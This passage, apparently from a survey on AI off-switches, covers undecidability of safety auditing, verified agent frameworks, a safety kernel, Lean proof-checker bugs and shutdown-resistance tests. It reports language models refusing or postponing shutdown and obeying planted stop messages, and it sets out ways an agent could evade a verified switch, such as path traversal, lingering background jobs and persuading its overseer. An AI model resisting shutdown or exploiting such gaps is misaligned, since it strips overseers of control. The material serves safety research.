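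For ordinary agents, Kang and Kim's classification also applies to Nayebi's problem. Nayebi counts an agent as unsafe if it has a positive probability of ever committing a violation, which means that some finite run with positive probability contains one. The problem is therefore in Σ<sub>1</sub>, provided that an auditor can recognise such a run.

Nayebi's claim is instead about agents that can consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers questions no algorithm can decide. An auditor with an oracle for the halting problem could audit every ordinary agent by asking whether a search for a violation would ever halt. But if the agents could consult the oracle too, Turing's argument would apply again, and the auditor could not audit all of them. Even with a stronger oracle, he still couldn't audit all agents that had that oracle as well.

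So for every oracle, there is a class of agents that it cannot audit, but this does not imply that there is one class that no oracle can audit. Each stronger oracle creates a new, harder auditing problem, while the problem of auditing ordinary agents remains in Σ<sub>1</sub>.

The proof also mistakenly places the set of unsafe agents with an oracle of level *k* in Π<sub>*k*+1</sub>. The formula it uses, "for all times, no violation has occurred", describes the safe agents, so the unsafe ones belong in Σ<sub>*k*+1</sub>. At the lowest level, the mistake would contradict Nayebi's undecidability theorem. If the set of unsafe agents were in both Σ<sub>1</sub> and Π<sub>1</sub>, an auditor could search for evidence of a violation and evidence of safety at the same time. One search would always succeed, so the problem would be decidable. The February 2026 version repeats the mistake. Correcting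 it does not affect the undecidability result, which has a separate proof.

The oracles also matter less in practice than the claim suggests. Nayebi applies the claim to proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge. But by the paper's classification, an ordinary algorithm can check the record of a debate, so an agent that could consult such records would be no more powerful than an ordinary program.

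### Agents built to be provable

The main reply to these theorems is that nobody needs to audit every possible agent. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) accepts the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues but notes that it applies only to auditing arbitrary programs. An engineer usually has one particular agent to audit and can often choose how to build it.

Kang and Kim likewise note that although their theorem rules out a procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones, a particular program may still have a proof of safety, usually an inductive invariant. For the agent *A<sub>P</sub>*, a change of design can make such a proof possible. As long as the agent can cut the wire, nobody can prove it safe without proving that *P* never halts. If the wire runs through steel conduit, the agent is safe whether or not *P* halts, so its safety can be proved without analyzing *P*.

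This works because it makes one of the theorem's assumptions false. Kang and Kim assume that at least one program is unsafe, and that first simulating another program neither causes nor prevents a violation. With the conduit, no program can cut the wire, so the first assumption fails. A timer that cuts the agent's power after an hour makes the second fail, since a long simulation would use up the time. But the timer would not stop an agent from cutting the wire in the first minute.

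*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) generalises this approach. A finite set of operations that have been proved aligned can be combined into an unlimited number of AI systems that are also provably aligned. Melo and colleagues conclude that alignment should come from a system's architecture and not from checks on a finished model. The approach works only if the rules for combining operations preserve alignment, as the example of the two robots with the covered wire showed.

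They also propose that an AI system should always have to stop after finitely many steps. An auditor could then check any one input by running the system to the end. This would not settle the question for all inputs, because there may be infinitely many of them, and the system could still cut the wire before it stops.

Restricting the design excludes some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any correct set of rules for approving programs must do this. If the rules take *n* bits to write down, they leave out a safe program of only about *n* bits. A gatekeeper can accept this loss if the approved list includes every program he is obliged to allow and none that he must refuse. For an off switch, refusing a safe agent is usually a much smaller mistake than approving one that can disable the switch.

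Nayebi also lists restricting the class of agents as an option but thinks people are unlikely to do it. This objection is strong if the restriction applies to the agent's reasoning, but weaker if it covers only what the agent can do to the switch, because the agent behind the conduit can still simulate any program.

### Finite memory

One could also object, as with the neural-network controllers, that the theorems don't apply to real machines, which have finite memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> states. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, it must repeat a state within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and then loop forever. If it has not cut the wire by then, it never will, so the halting problem for such a machine is decidable.

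Kang and Kim accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice. With 100 bits of memory, a machine running a billion steps per second could take about 40 trillion years to repeat a state, and real computers have billions of bits. Franco and Gershenson show that safety is decidable if the agent's context, the values it handles and its running time are all bounded, but that the problem is PSPACE-complete and therefore still intractable, even with a less crude method. Pérez-Acle likewise proves that if programs have a time limit, any checker that is always correct must spend almost the whole limit on some programs.

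The objection is therefore right that "impossible" is too strong, but auditing arbitrary agents remains almost as hard in practice. These results concern the worst case, and a particular finite system may be easy to check. The proof about the conduit takes the same few lines however much memory the agent has, even an unlimited amount. Memory size matters only to an auditor who has to follow what the agent computes.

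The objection also assumes that *n* is fixed. An agent may be able to keep adding to its memory by renting storage on other computers, so an auditor who relied on a bound of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would first have to prove that the agent cannot do this.

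## Verified software between an agent and its off switch: PocketFlow and a safety kernel

The steel conduit made it possible to prove an agent safe without analyzing its reasoning. A language-model agent usually has no wire within reach, but it acts through ordinary software, which engineers can verify.

The idea is older than language-model agents. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens to the deferential robot in the off-switch game if its programmers make a mistake. CIRL is the general setting of that game, where an agent learns what a person values from their behaviour. In one example, a plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the overseer, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The agent has a 10% chance of containing a sign error, which makes it value the bad plan at 54. So in 5% of cases it carries out a plan worth −50, whatever the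 overseer tells it. The overseer loses 2.5 on average from these cases and can gain at most 2 from the agent, so he would be better off without it.

An off switch makes no difference if the agent obeys it only when it sees a reason to, because the faulty agent sees none. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the overseer can ask for the safe alternative and order a shutdown if the agent starts the plan anyway. He then gets 1 from a working agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. This benefit disappears if the faulty agent can avoid the situation in which the order takes effect.

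Carey concluded that an off switch should not depend on the rest of the system working correctly, and proposed a small, simple shutdown module whose code engineers could verify. The module must be able to override the agent's actions. The agent must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have some small incentive to keep it. These requirements should hold even if the agent's goals, initial beliefs or list of actions contain errors. Recent work tries to prove that software can override the agent, and to keep that software out of the agent's reach so that the agent's incentives matter less.

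### Proving the framework instead of the agent

A language model only produces text. A program called an agentic framework reads that text and carries out the action it specifies. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove properties of this framework without assuming anything about the model.

Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes conditions that the code must meet, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them for every input. The AI appears in the Dafny program as a method with no body, which returns a value of the type "Action". Moon and Varshney call this method a *havoc oracle*. Since it has no code to analyse, the verifier has to allow for every value of that type. A proof under this assumption holds for an obedient model, a hostile one and one that picks actions at random.

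The framework is a transition system in which each step has a state *s*, an action *a* from the AI, an event *e* and a next state *s*′. An event is an effect on the outside world, such as reading a file, or "no effect" if the framework rejects the action. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) determines which steps are acceptable.

There are two such systems. The abstract model *M* is a short description of safe behaviour, and the concrete model *I* follows the framework's actual control loop. To connect them, the engineer defines which states of *M* correspond to which states of *I*, and likewise for events. *I* *refines* *M* if three conditions hold:

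- **R1:** The two initial states correspond.
- **R2:** Suppose two states correspond and *I* can take a step from its state with action *a*. Then *M* can take a step from its own state with the same action, and the two events and the two next states correspond.
- **R3:** Whenever two steps match in this way and the abstract one obeys Π<sub>*M*</sub>, the concrete one obeys Π<sub>*I*</sub>.

The soundness theorem states that if *M* obeys its policy for every sequence of actions, and *I* refines *M*, then *I* obeys its policy for every sequence of actions. The proof starts with an arbitrary run of *I*. R1 gives a starting point in *M*, and R2 gives a matching step in *M* for each step of the run, using the same action. These steps form a run of *M*, which obeys Π<sub>*M*</sub> by assumption, so by R3 every step of the original run obeys Π<sub>*I*</sub>.

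The argument goes one step at a time, so it covers runs of any length. The Dafny version covers finite runs of every length, which is enough for a safety property.

The theorem concerns events in the model. To apply it to a deployed system, Moon and Varshney must assume that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework's typed actions, and that every such effect appears as an event in the model. They call this assumption *effect exclusivity*.

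### The proof of PocketFlow

PocketFlow is an open-source framework of about 100 lines. A developer describes an agent as a graph of nodes, and the framework moves from node to node along the edge whose label matches the action that the current node returned. Moon and Varshney verified this loop for an interface with four kinds of action, under a policy with three rules:

1. The agent may read only files inside a chosen workspace folder.
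2. It may call only the tools on an approved list.
3. It may not exceed a fixed number of steps.

The proof has one lemma for R1 and one for R2. The R2 lemma needs an inductive invariant stronger than the policy, as the locked cabinet did. This invariant combines the limit on steps with conditions such as the length of the recorded history matching the step count. Once Dafny accepts the proof, its compiler translates the verified code into Python, and a small piece of unverified code passes the language model's choices to the Python program. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled program on a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

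Large language models wrote the specification, the models and the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped explore the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the reasoning. A language model with access to the code might write an empty specification, one that merely redescribes the code and is satisfied whether or not the code is safe. Moon and Varshney therefore set up an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property gets the list of action types and a template, but not the code. Later steps have access to the code but cannot weaken the property.

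In the formula used to support the barrier, the property adds no information about the code beyond what the template, the action types and the language model's weights provide. Including the weights matters because PocketFlow's code has been public since 2024, so they may already encode some of it.

Each specification also has to pass three gates before the final verification:

- **Resolution:** Dafny can parse and type-check the specification within thirty seconds.
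- **Vacuity:** The pipeline reduces the invariant to a bare minimum and empties the lemmas. Verification must now fail. If it still succeeds, the specification was not demanding anything.
- **Discrimination:** A language model inserts a plausible mistake into the proof file. Verification must fail again.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through the two agents' graphs passed all three gates, and Dafny verified each path in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. A larger language model would not lengthen these times, because the proof does not include the model. The verifiers for neural-network controllers had to analyze the network's computations, which made a network of 68,000 weights difficult to verify.

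The gates still let one empty specification through. The document agent is allowed to open only documents on an approved list, but the template had fields for tool calls and none for documents. Behind the barrier, the language model treated opening a document as a kind of tool call, so the rule about approved tools placed some restriction on opening documents. Without the barrier, the model distinguished the two and left the tool-call field permanently empty. "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because no tool calls were recorded. The specification passed every gate and Dafny accepted the proof, but nothing restricted which documents the agent could open.

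An off switch could fail in the same way. Suppose the template calls its stop flag "stopped", while the framework uses a variable called "halted". If "stopped" always stays 0, then the rule "no effects once stopped is 1" is true whatever the agent does, so proving it is useless. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every field a rule mentions can take on a value. For the flag, that means proving that some run sets it to 1.

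### A stop flag in the same framework

PocketFlow's policy has no rule about shutdown. The following policy is an illustration of how one could look, and is not from the paper.

The state includes a flag *f*, which is 0 at the start and 1 once the overseer has called a stop. Each step has two inputs. One is the AI's action *a*, and the other is *p*, which is 1 if the overseer presses the button during that step and 0 if he doesn't. The verifier has to allow for every combination of *a* and *p*. A step from *f* to *f*′ with event *e* is acceptable if

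- *f*′ = *f* ∨ *p*, and
- if *f*′ = 1, then *e* is "no effect".

The formula for *f*′ doesn't contain *a*, so no action can set or clear the flag. The condition on *e* prevents any effect in the step when the overseer presses the button and in every step while the flag remains set.

The overseer wants a guarantee that, over a whole run, nothing happens after a press. The proof shows by induction that after *n* steps, *f* is 1 exactly if he has pressed the button during one of them.

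1. Base case: after zero steps, *f* is 0 and he has not pressed the button.
2. Step: suppose the claim holds after *n* steps. The next step sets the flag to *f* ∨ *p*, which is 1 exactly if he pressed earlier or presses now. The claim therefore holds after *n* + 1 steps, whatever action the AI chose.
3. Conclusion: if he presses during step *k*, the flag is 1 at the end of that step and of every later one, so none of these steps has an effect.

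To apply this to real software, an engineer would prove that her framework refines the model. Suppose the framework has a "start new session" action that resets all its variables, including the flag. When *f* = 1, this action sets it to 0. The abstract model has no matching step, so R2 fails and Dafny rejects the proof.

This works only if the button is an input. If a press were just an event that might occur, a framework with no connection to the button would pass, because none of its steps would include a press and each would match an abstract step without one. Refinement preserves requirements that apply to every run, but it allows the concrete system to have fewer runs, and removing runs can make shutdown impossible, as in the gridworld. Moon and Varshney assume that both systems have at least one step for every state and every input. Since *p* is an input, the framework must be able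 to respond to a press in every state.

In the model, the overseer then has a form of standing control, because a single press stops all further effects whatever the agent does. The flag also satisfies noninterference, meaning that it has the same value at every step in any two runs with the same presses, even if the agent acts differently.

### What gets past the framework

The last result holds only "with the same presses", and the chatbot that shapes the request to shut it down can influence those presses just by sending messages, which any chat framework has to permit. The proof would still go through if users who ought to stop the chatbot never pressed the button, because the flag would follow the presses exactly. In Carey and Everitt's terms, the proof can establish a form of obedience but not vigilance.

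Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because these depend on what the AI's words mean, not on which type of action it takes. An engineer could narrow the interface so that the agent sends the overseer only fixed status codes, or nothing at all. That would remove much of the opportunity for persuasion, but the overseer still has to judge the agent, and most of the evidence he could use comes from the agent.

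Some effects also outlast the action that started them. Before someone presses the off switch, the agent might use an approved tool to schedule a payment or launch a background program. The model records this as one permitted event and records nothing after the press. The proof about events is still correct, but the program keeps running. As with the agent that copies itself, the engineer has to block such tools or make the switch also stop whatever they can start.

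The model also leaves out concurrency and timing. In the illustration, a press always falls within a step, but in a real framework a tool call might take an hour, and a simple loop would not check the button until the call returned. The policy also lets the language model keep computing after the press, as long as the computation has no effect. If "off" means the process has ended or the power is cut, the engineer needs a further requirement, preferably with a deadline.

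The proof guarantees little for a framework that permits broad actions. Moon and Varshney warn that if one permitted action is to run any shell command, the guarantee is only as strong as the limits on that command. An agent with such a tool might be able to edit the memory or the file that holds the stop flag. An accurate model would have to let this action change *f*, and the induction would fail at that step.

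### A vendor's safety kernel

The compiled PocketFlow is a Python program. An agent that can run code in the same process may be able to replace the verified loop, and the proof would not cover the replacement. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) start from this problem in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*. They work for ARYA Labs, which makes the kernel and ran the evaluation itself.

The kernel is a separate Rust program that must authorise each consequential action before it happens. The design places it on the only path between the agent and the outside world. If the kernel is unreachable or gives an invalid answer, the action does not go ahead, and the agent will not start without it. This makes the system *fail-closed*, meaning that it stops when its control breaks, like the fail-safe wiring in the three-state game. Dobrin and Chmiel report proofs of this property at two levels.

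The proof about a model uses Z3, a program that decides whether any assignment of values can make a logical formula true. It shows that in every state of the model where the configuration is fail-closed and the gate lets a request pass, the kernel has answered "allow" and no transmission error has occurred. Z3 searched for a state that violates this property and showed that none exists.

Dobrin and Chmiel use Z3 to check that the theorem is not vacuous, and it finds that a fail-open configuration is possible. This shows that assuming a fail-closed configuration excludes something. It does not show that a fail-closed gate ever lets a request pass, and if it never did, the theorem would be vacuously true. They also report non-vacuity checks for individual gates, which may settle this.

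The proof about the code uses Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust. It covers one function in the software that sends requests to the kernel. This function is a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests after repeated failures. It is in one of three states:

| State | Further condition | Does the breaker permit a request? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed (normal operation) | none | yes |
| Open (after failures) | waiting time not over | no |
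| Open (after failures) | waiting time over | yes |
| Half-open (testing recovery) | no trial request under way | yes |
| Half-open (testing recovery) | trial request under way | no |

The function's inputs are the state and two yes-or-no facts, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Kani verified four properties, called harnesses, which together confirm that the function permits a request only in the rows marked "yes". Kani is a bounded checker, but the result is complete for this function because it covers every possible input. The project also includes an ordinary test of the twelve cases, which confirms the same thing. The running program calls the verified function itself, so no separate model can drift from the code.

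The proof covers only that function. A permit only lets a request go to the kernel, which can still refuse it. Kani did not check that the program works out the two yes-or-no facts correctly from its clock and locks, or that the kernel applies the right policy. Dobrin and Chmiel write that the two proofs together "discharge the central safety claim of the paper", which is too strong. The claim also includes rejecting invalid signatures and stopping the agent when the kernel disappears, and they list signature checking and policy evaluation among the parts they have tested but not proved.

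Tests are also the only evidence that the kernel can contain an agent. The company attached the kernel to a self-improving AI system in a copy of its production environment and had an adversarial agent try to rewrite the safety-critical code. Of 1,000 attempted self-modifications, the kernel blocked all 704 that targeted that code and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. After the testers engaged the kill switch, the kernel blocked another 300 modifications, 91 of them harmless.

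If the 704 attacks were independent samples of what an attacker might do, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of such attacks succeed. But an attacker who finds one method that works can use it every time, so the success rate over known methods is a poor guide to whether the next attacker will succeed. Dobrin and Chmiel state that the result covers only the kinds of attack they tried. They assumed that the adversary could not read the operator's signing key, and they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack the system. They also did not confirm that the changes the kernel authorised took lasting effect.

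Despite its name, the kill-switch test shows only that the kernel stopped approving modifications, not that the AI system stopped running.

The company also translated the kernel from Python to Rust. The two versions gave identical results on all 1,000 test requests, apart from a few fields such as timestamps. But after deployment, a daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that the sampled tests had missed.

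PocketFlow has a proof about its whole control loop, but it relies on other software to keep the agent away from that loop. The safety kernel is already separate from the agent, but it has a proof of only one small function in its code. An engineer could combine these strengths by running a verified loop, with a stop flag, as a separate process.

### What the proof still relies on

Even that combination would depend on things outside the proof. Kang and Kim list four conditions under which a proof of safety guarantees that the deployed system is safe:

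1. The verifier accepts only valid proofs.
2. The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent.
3. The formal definition of safety captures what people mean by it.
4. The deployed system can do nothing that its model cannot.

The proof itself establishes none of these.

Dafny's verifier is part of what Moon and Varshney have to trust, and like any program, it can have bugs. Lean, the proof assistant behind many recent AI-generated proofs, checks every proof with a central program called the kernel. In the summer of 2026, people and AI systems found several ways to make the kernel accept a proof of "False". Any statement follows from "False", including "this agent cannot disable its off switch".

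A bug fixed on 22 July could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as Lean's kernel. It did not affect comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). A second bug, fixed six days later, could be exploited even with comparator (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2*, 2026). In early August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) described a flaw in how the kernel handled nested types that allowed a proof of 0 = 1 even with full checking on.

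One of the problems described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) was in Lean's memory management, not its logic. Lean uses a 32-bit counter to track how many references a program holds to each object. On a computer with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could overflow this counter, corrupt the kernel's memory and use the error to prove "False". A researcher at OpenAI reported this bug and two others, all found with the company's internal models.

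Independent checkers help, but they have bugs too. One called nanoda was unaffected by the bug of 28 July, but the person who discovered that bug wrote a single proof that exploited it in Lean and a different bug in nanoda. Nanoda also accepted one of the false proofs in August, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Kang and Kim also suggest proving the kernel correct in another theory and keeping it small enough for people to check.

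The three bugs that OpenAI reported need deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from an untrusted source. They pose little risk to an engineer who writes her own proof about an off switch. The risk is greater if an AI system writes the proof, as in the PocketFlow pipeline, particularly if that system is the agent or resembles it.

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, true or false. If a theory is consistent, any safety property it proves about a model holds in that model. Suppose a theory proved that the agent never has an effect after the off switch is pressed, but in the model the agent could have one. Some finite run would then show the violation, and the theory could prove that this run exists by working through its steps. The theory would therefore prove both a statement and its negation, so it would be inconsistent.

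Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so this condition remains an assumption. It is probably the least worrying of the four, because all proofs in the same theory share it and logicians have studied it for a century. The proof about the stop flag also needs only "or", "if" and induction on the number of steps.

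A proof can be valid and still concern the wrong property. PocketFlow's rule about files is an example. The rule, as written in Dafny, requires every recorded path to start with the path of the workspace folder. If that folder is /work, the path /work/../switch/config meets the rule, even though the two dots lead out of the folder. Unless other code resolves the dots first, the agent could read a file about its off switch without breaking the rule.

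The stop flag has the same weakness, because "no effect" covers only the effects that somebody has defined as events. If the list of events includes file access and network traffic but not the text on the overseer's screen, the agent can keep writing to the overseer after he has pressed the button. No verifier can detect this omission, so a person has to compare the definition with what they want.

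**The model and the deployed system**

Moon and Varshney's effect exclusivity is a case of this condition. Their theorem would not cover a tool that opens its own network connection, a fault in Python or a flaw in the operating system. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026 that for nearly a decade had let ordinary Linux programs gain full control of the machine. They therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox to limit the damage if the agent gets around the framework.

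Lean itself has had a gap of this kind. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short, invalid proof that Lean marked as correct. The kernel's logic was sound, but the compiled code for a function that extracts pieces of text behaved differently from the function's mathematical definition. A verified framework could fail in the same way if its compiled Python behaved differently from its Dafny code.

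Kang and Kim regard the breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a failure of this condition, because the deployed environment could do something that the tested model of it did not include. They point out that mathematics doesn't have this problem, because its theorems don't have to match a deployed system. A proof about an off switch can't replace comparing the model with the real system, which someone has to do every time either one changes.

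Moon and Varshney argue that this remaining gap is an engineering problem that does not grow with the AI's abilities, because the framework is fixed code. This is correct for the theorem, which already allows for every action, but less convincing for the deployed system. A more capable agent is more likely to find existing flaws, as Soares and colleagues feared and as AI systems did in Lean's kernel. Carey's requirement that the agent have no incentive to remove the module therefore still matters. If the agent has no reason to look for a gap between the model and the real system, an engineer's mistake is less likely to leave the overseer without a working off switch.

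## Shutdown tests and runtime monitors for language-model agents

Nobody can prove that a language model with billions of parameters has no tendency to resist shutdown. Developers instead test how models respond to shutdown requests, and they monitor agents at runtime.

Palisade Research, an AI safety company, published a set of shutdown tests in September 2025. According to Thorstad, its researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that the next step would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported the company's suggestion that models may be developing a "survival drive". Thorstad finds the result less surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than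 interrupt it.

The rates also depended heavily on the instructions. When the user told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%. A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply.

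### A signed request in a recorded conversation

Palisade tested a single task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, describe a way to turn any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test:

1. Take a recorded conversation, including the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls.
2. Cut it off at a chosen point, for example halfway through.
3. Insert a shutdown request there, give the conversation to the model under test and record its response.

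A language model may be unable to distinguish a stop message from its operator from one that a stranger planted in a file. The test software therefore signs each stop message with a cryptographic key, and the model's instructions identify the operator's key. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or request a signature check. If it requests a check, it receives the result and can respond again. The software never executes the model's commands.

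ShutdownMod inserts the shutdown request by hand, which is the intervention do(*H* = 0) in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience, so it tests for a form of obedience. It can't detect an agent that manipulates its operator into never requesting shutdown. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent would score as fully compliant.

The tests used 50 recordings from each of three sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs to fix in software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. The six requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. With ten positions for each request, this makes 3,000 planned tests per model and source, or 63,000 for the seven models. About 2% of the Terminal-Bench responses were excluded because of formatting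 problems.

| Model | SWE-bench: stopped | SWE-bench: non-compliant | Terminal-Bench: stopped | Terminal-Bench: non-compliant | SWE-chat: stopped | SWE-chat: non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 97.4% | 0.9% | 73.9% | 11.7% | 89.9% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.6% | 3.6% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 97.4% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 3.9% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 0.6% | 98.8% | 1.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
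| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.4% | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 98.0% | 0.0% |
| Fable 5 | 97.1% | 0.1% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% |

"Non-compliant" means the model postponed, refused or continued its task. The two figures for a source don't add up to 100% because some replies were neither non-compliant nor registered as a stop, for instance because they were empty or malformed. Fable 5 was never non-compliant on Terminal-Bench, but 6.1% of its replies there did not register a stop. The "stopped" column is the better measure if an off switch depends on the agent's reply, because a malformed reply then leaves the agent running just as a refusal does.

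The signature check's apparent effect also depends on how non-compliance is measured. Biyani and colleagues report that DeepSeek's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench was 6.7% without the check and 8.5% with it, but these figures use different measures. The 6.7% comes from a smaller experiment with about 300 responses per model on each benchmark, and it counts every reply that didn't register a stop as non-compliant. By that measure, DeepSeek's rate with the check was 28.5%, while Kimi's fell from 29.1% without the check to 5.9% with it. The more complicated procedure may have confused some models and reassured others.

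Some of the models also stopped when they should not have. The researchers planted 32 unauthorised shutdown requests per model in files and query results, again without a signature check. Gemini stopped for 26 of them, Grok for 15 and Qwen for none. If an agent obeys any text asking it to stop, anyone who can write to its files can shut it down.

### Stated reasons for continuing

A separate AI system sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason the agent gave. On Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious in 38.6% of these replies and put the task first in 22.0%. On SWE-bench, it gave no reason in 52.1% and said the work was nearly finished in 14.4%. In one case, Kimi confirmed the signature on a scheduled shutdown, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. In another, Kimi treated the budget warning as a reason to work faster.

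Some of the failures look like misunderstandings. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the agent accepted the request without asking for a delay but chose "postpone". Biyani and colleagues caution that the labels describe what the agents wrote and do not establish their motives.

Doubt about who sent the request may explain many of Qwen's failures. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen failed to comply in 1.8% of the tests in which it had confirmed the signature and in 28.7% of the others. But the agents chose whether to check, so these figures don't show that checking made them comply.

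### What 300 tests without a failure establish

Suppose an agent fails to stop with probability *p*, independently in each test. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent passes all 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be less than 5%. But a 1% failure rate would still mean about 100 failures in 10,000 runs. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. No finite number of tests would lower it to zero, so testing alone cannot prove a claim about every run.

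The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. In the experiment without signatures, Grok stopped in all 300 SWE-bench tests, but these used only 50 tasks, with six requests for each. An agent that stops once during a task may be likely to do so again during the same task. A cautious tester can therefore count tasks instead. None of the 50 produced a failure, so with 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of such tasks would produce any. This bound holds however strongly the six results for a task depend on each other, but it is almost six times as high as the bound that assumes independence. Biyani and colleagues calculated their own intervals by resampling whole tasks, and Grok's was 0% to 0%. They warn that such an interval does not establish zero risk.

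The bound also applies only to the distribution of tasks and requests that the tester sampled from. Under the same conditions on Terminal-Bench, Grok failed to stop in 22 of 300 tests. Of these failures, 17 followed the scheduled-shutdown message, which had caused none in 50 tests on SWE-bench. The two benchmarks also deliver the request differently, so the tasks may not be the only cause of the difference in results. Even so, a developer who had tested only on SWE-bench would have expected far fewer failures on Terminal-Bench.

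A further assumption is that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use. An agent that resisted shutdown only when it was sure nobody was testing it would pass any number of tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Transcripts from real use averaged 0.81, so the models rated the SWE-chat tests about as likely to be evaluations as real conversations. These estimates don't show whether the tested agents recognised that they were being tested.

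Even if all these assumptions hold, each test covers a limited time. ShutdownMod records one response, or a few if the agent checks the signature, and a reply that registers a stop doesn't show that the agent's process ends and stays ended. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) shows how to use finite runs to estimate the probability that an unlimited run has a given property. For a Markov chain, cutting the runs off adds an error of at most ε if each run lasts at least as long as the system's ε-recurrence time. Sampling adds another error of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if there are at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε<sup>2</sup>) runs. With ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, about 18,400 runs of that length give an estimate within two percentage points. A tester can choose the number of runs but is unlikely to know the recurrence time of a language-model agent.

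### What a log can show

A runtime monitor checks events as they happen, so its results don't depend on tests resembling real use. To check that the agent is off one step after the button is pressed, the monitor only needs to store whether the button was down at the previous step. If it was down and the agent is still running, the monitor reports a violation. Otherwise, it can report only that no violation has occurred so far, because the agent may ignore the next press. A rule with a ten-step deadline also requires a counter.

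The monitor should also read the state of the button and the process from sources that the agent cannot alter. If it reads only the agent's messages, it will record a shutdown when the agent agrees to stop, even if the process keeps running. The monitor can report a violation only after the agent has kept running past a button press, so the overseer needs a second way to stop the agent, such as cutting the power.

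An engineer cannot tell from one log whether shutdown remained possible when nobody requested it, because a working switch and a broken one can leave the same log. Occasional drills in which the engineer presses the switch can reduce this uncertainty. Each successful drill shows that the switch worked at that time, and the bound for tests without failures applies to a series of drills under the same assumptions.

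A single log can't show that the overseer would have made the same request if the agent had acted differently. That requires comparing at least two runs. With ShutdownMod, a tester can compare an agent's responses by giving the model the same recorded conversation twice and changing only the request. She can't return a human overseer to an earlier point in a conversation. She could use a simulated overseer and vary the agent's messages, but the result would be about the simulation. Biyani and colleagues suggest that future tests let agents influence whether and when a request is sent.

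### A model learned while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) uses the log to build a model of the agent. Developers first list the possible states and actions by hand. Each time the agent uses a tool, AgentGuard records the transition from one state to the next and updates a Markov decision process, estimating the transition probabilities from observed frequencies. At intervals, the model checker Storm computes the probabilities of PCTL properties in this model, and AgentGuard can raise an alarm if one crosses a threshold.

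Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. Its states include "collecting information" and "trying to fix the bug", and the checker estimates how likely the agent is to succeed and how many steps it will need. The paper presents this as a proof of concept and doesn't bound the learned model's error. It also states that runtime verification can't prove anything about paths the agent has not taken.

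An off switch shows how useful the method's guarantee is while the model is still incomplete. Suppose the developers define the states "running", "pressed" and "off".

- **Before the first press:** the model contains no path to "off". The requirement that shutdown stay possible therefore fails, even if the switch works. "After a press, off at the next step" holds, even if the switch is broken, because the model contains no presses.
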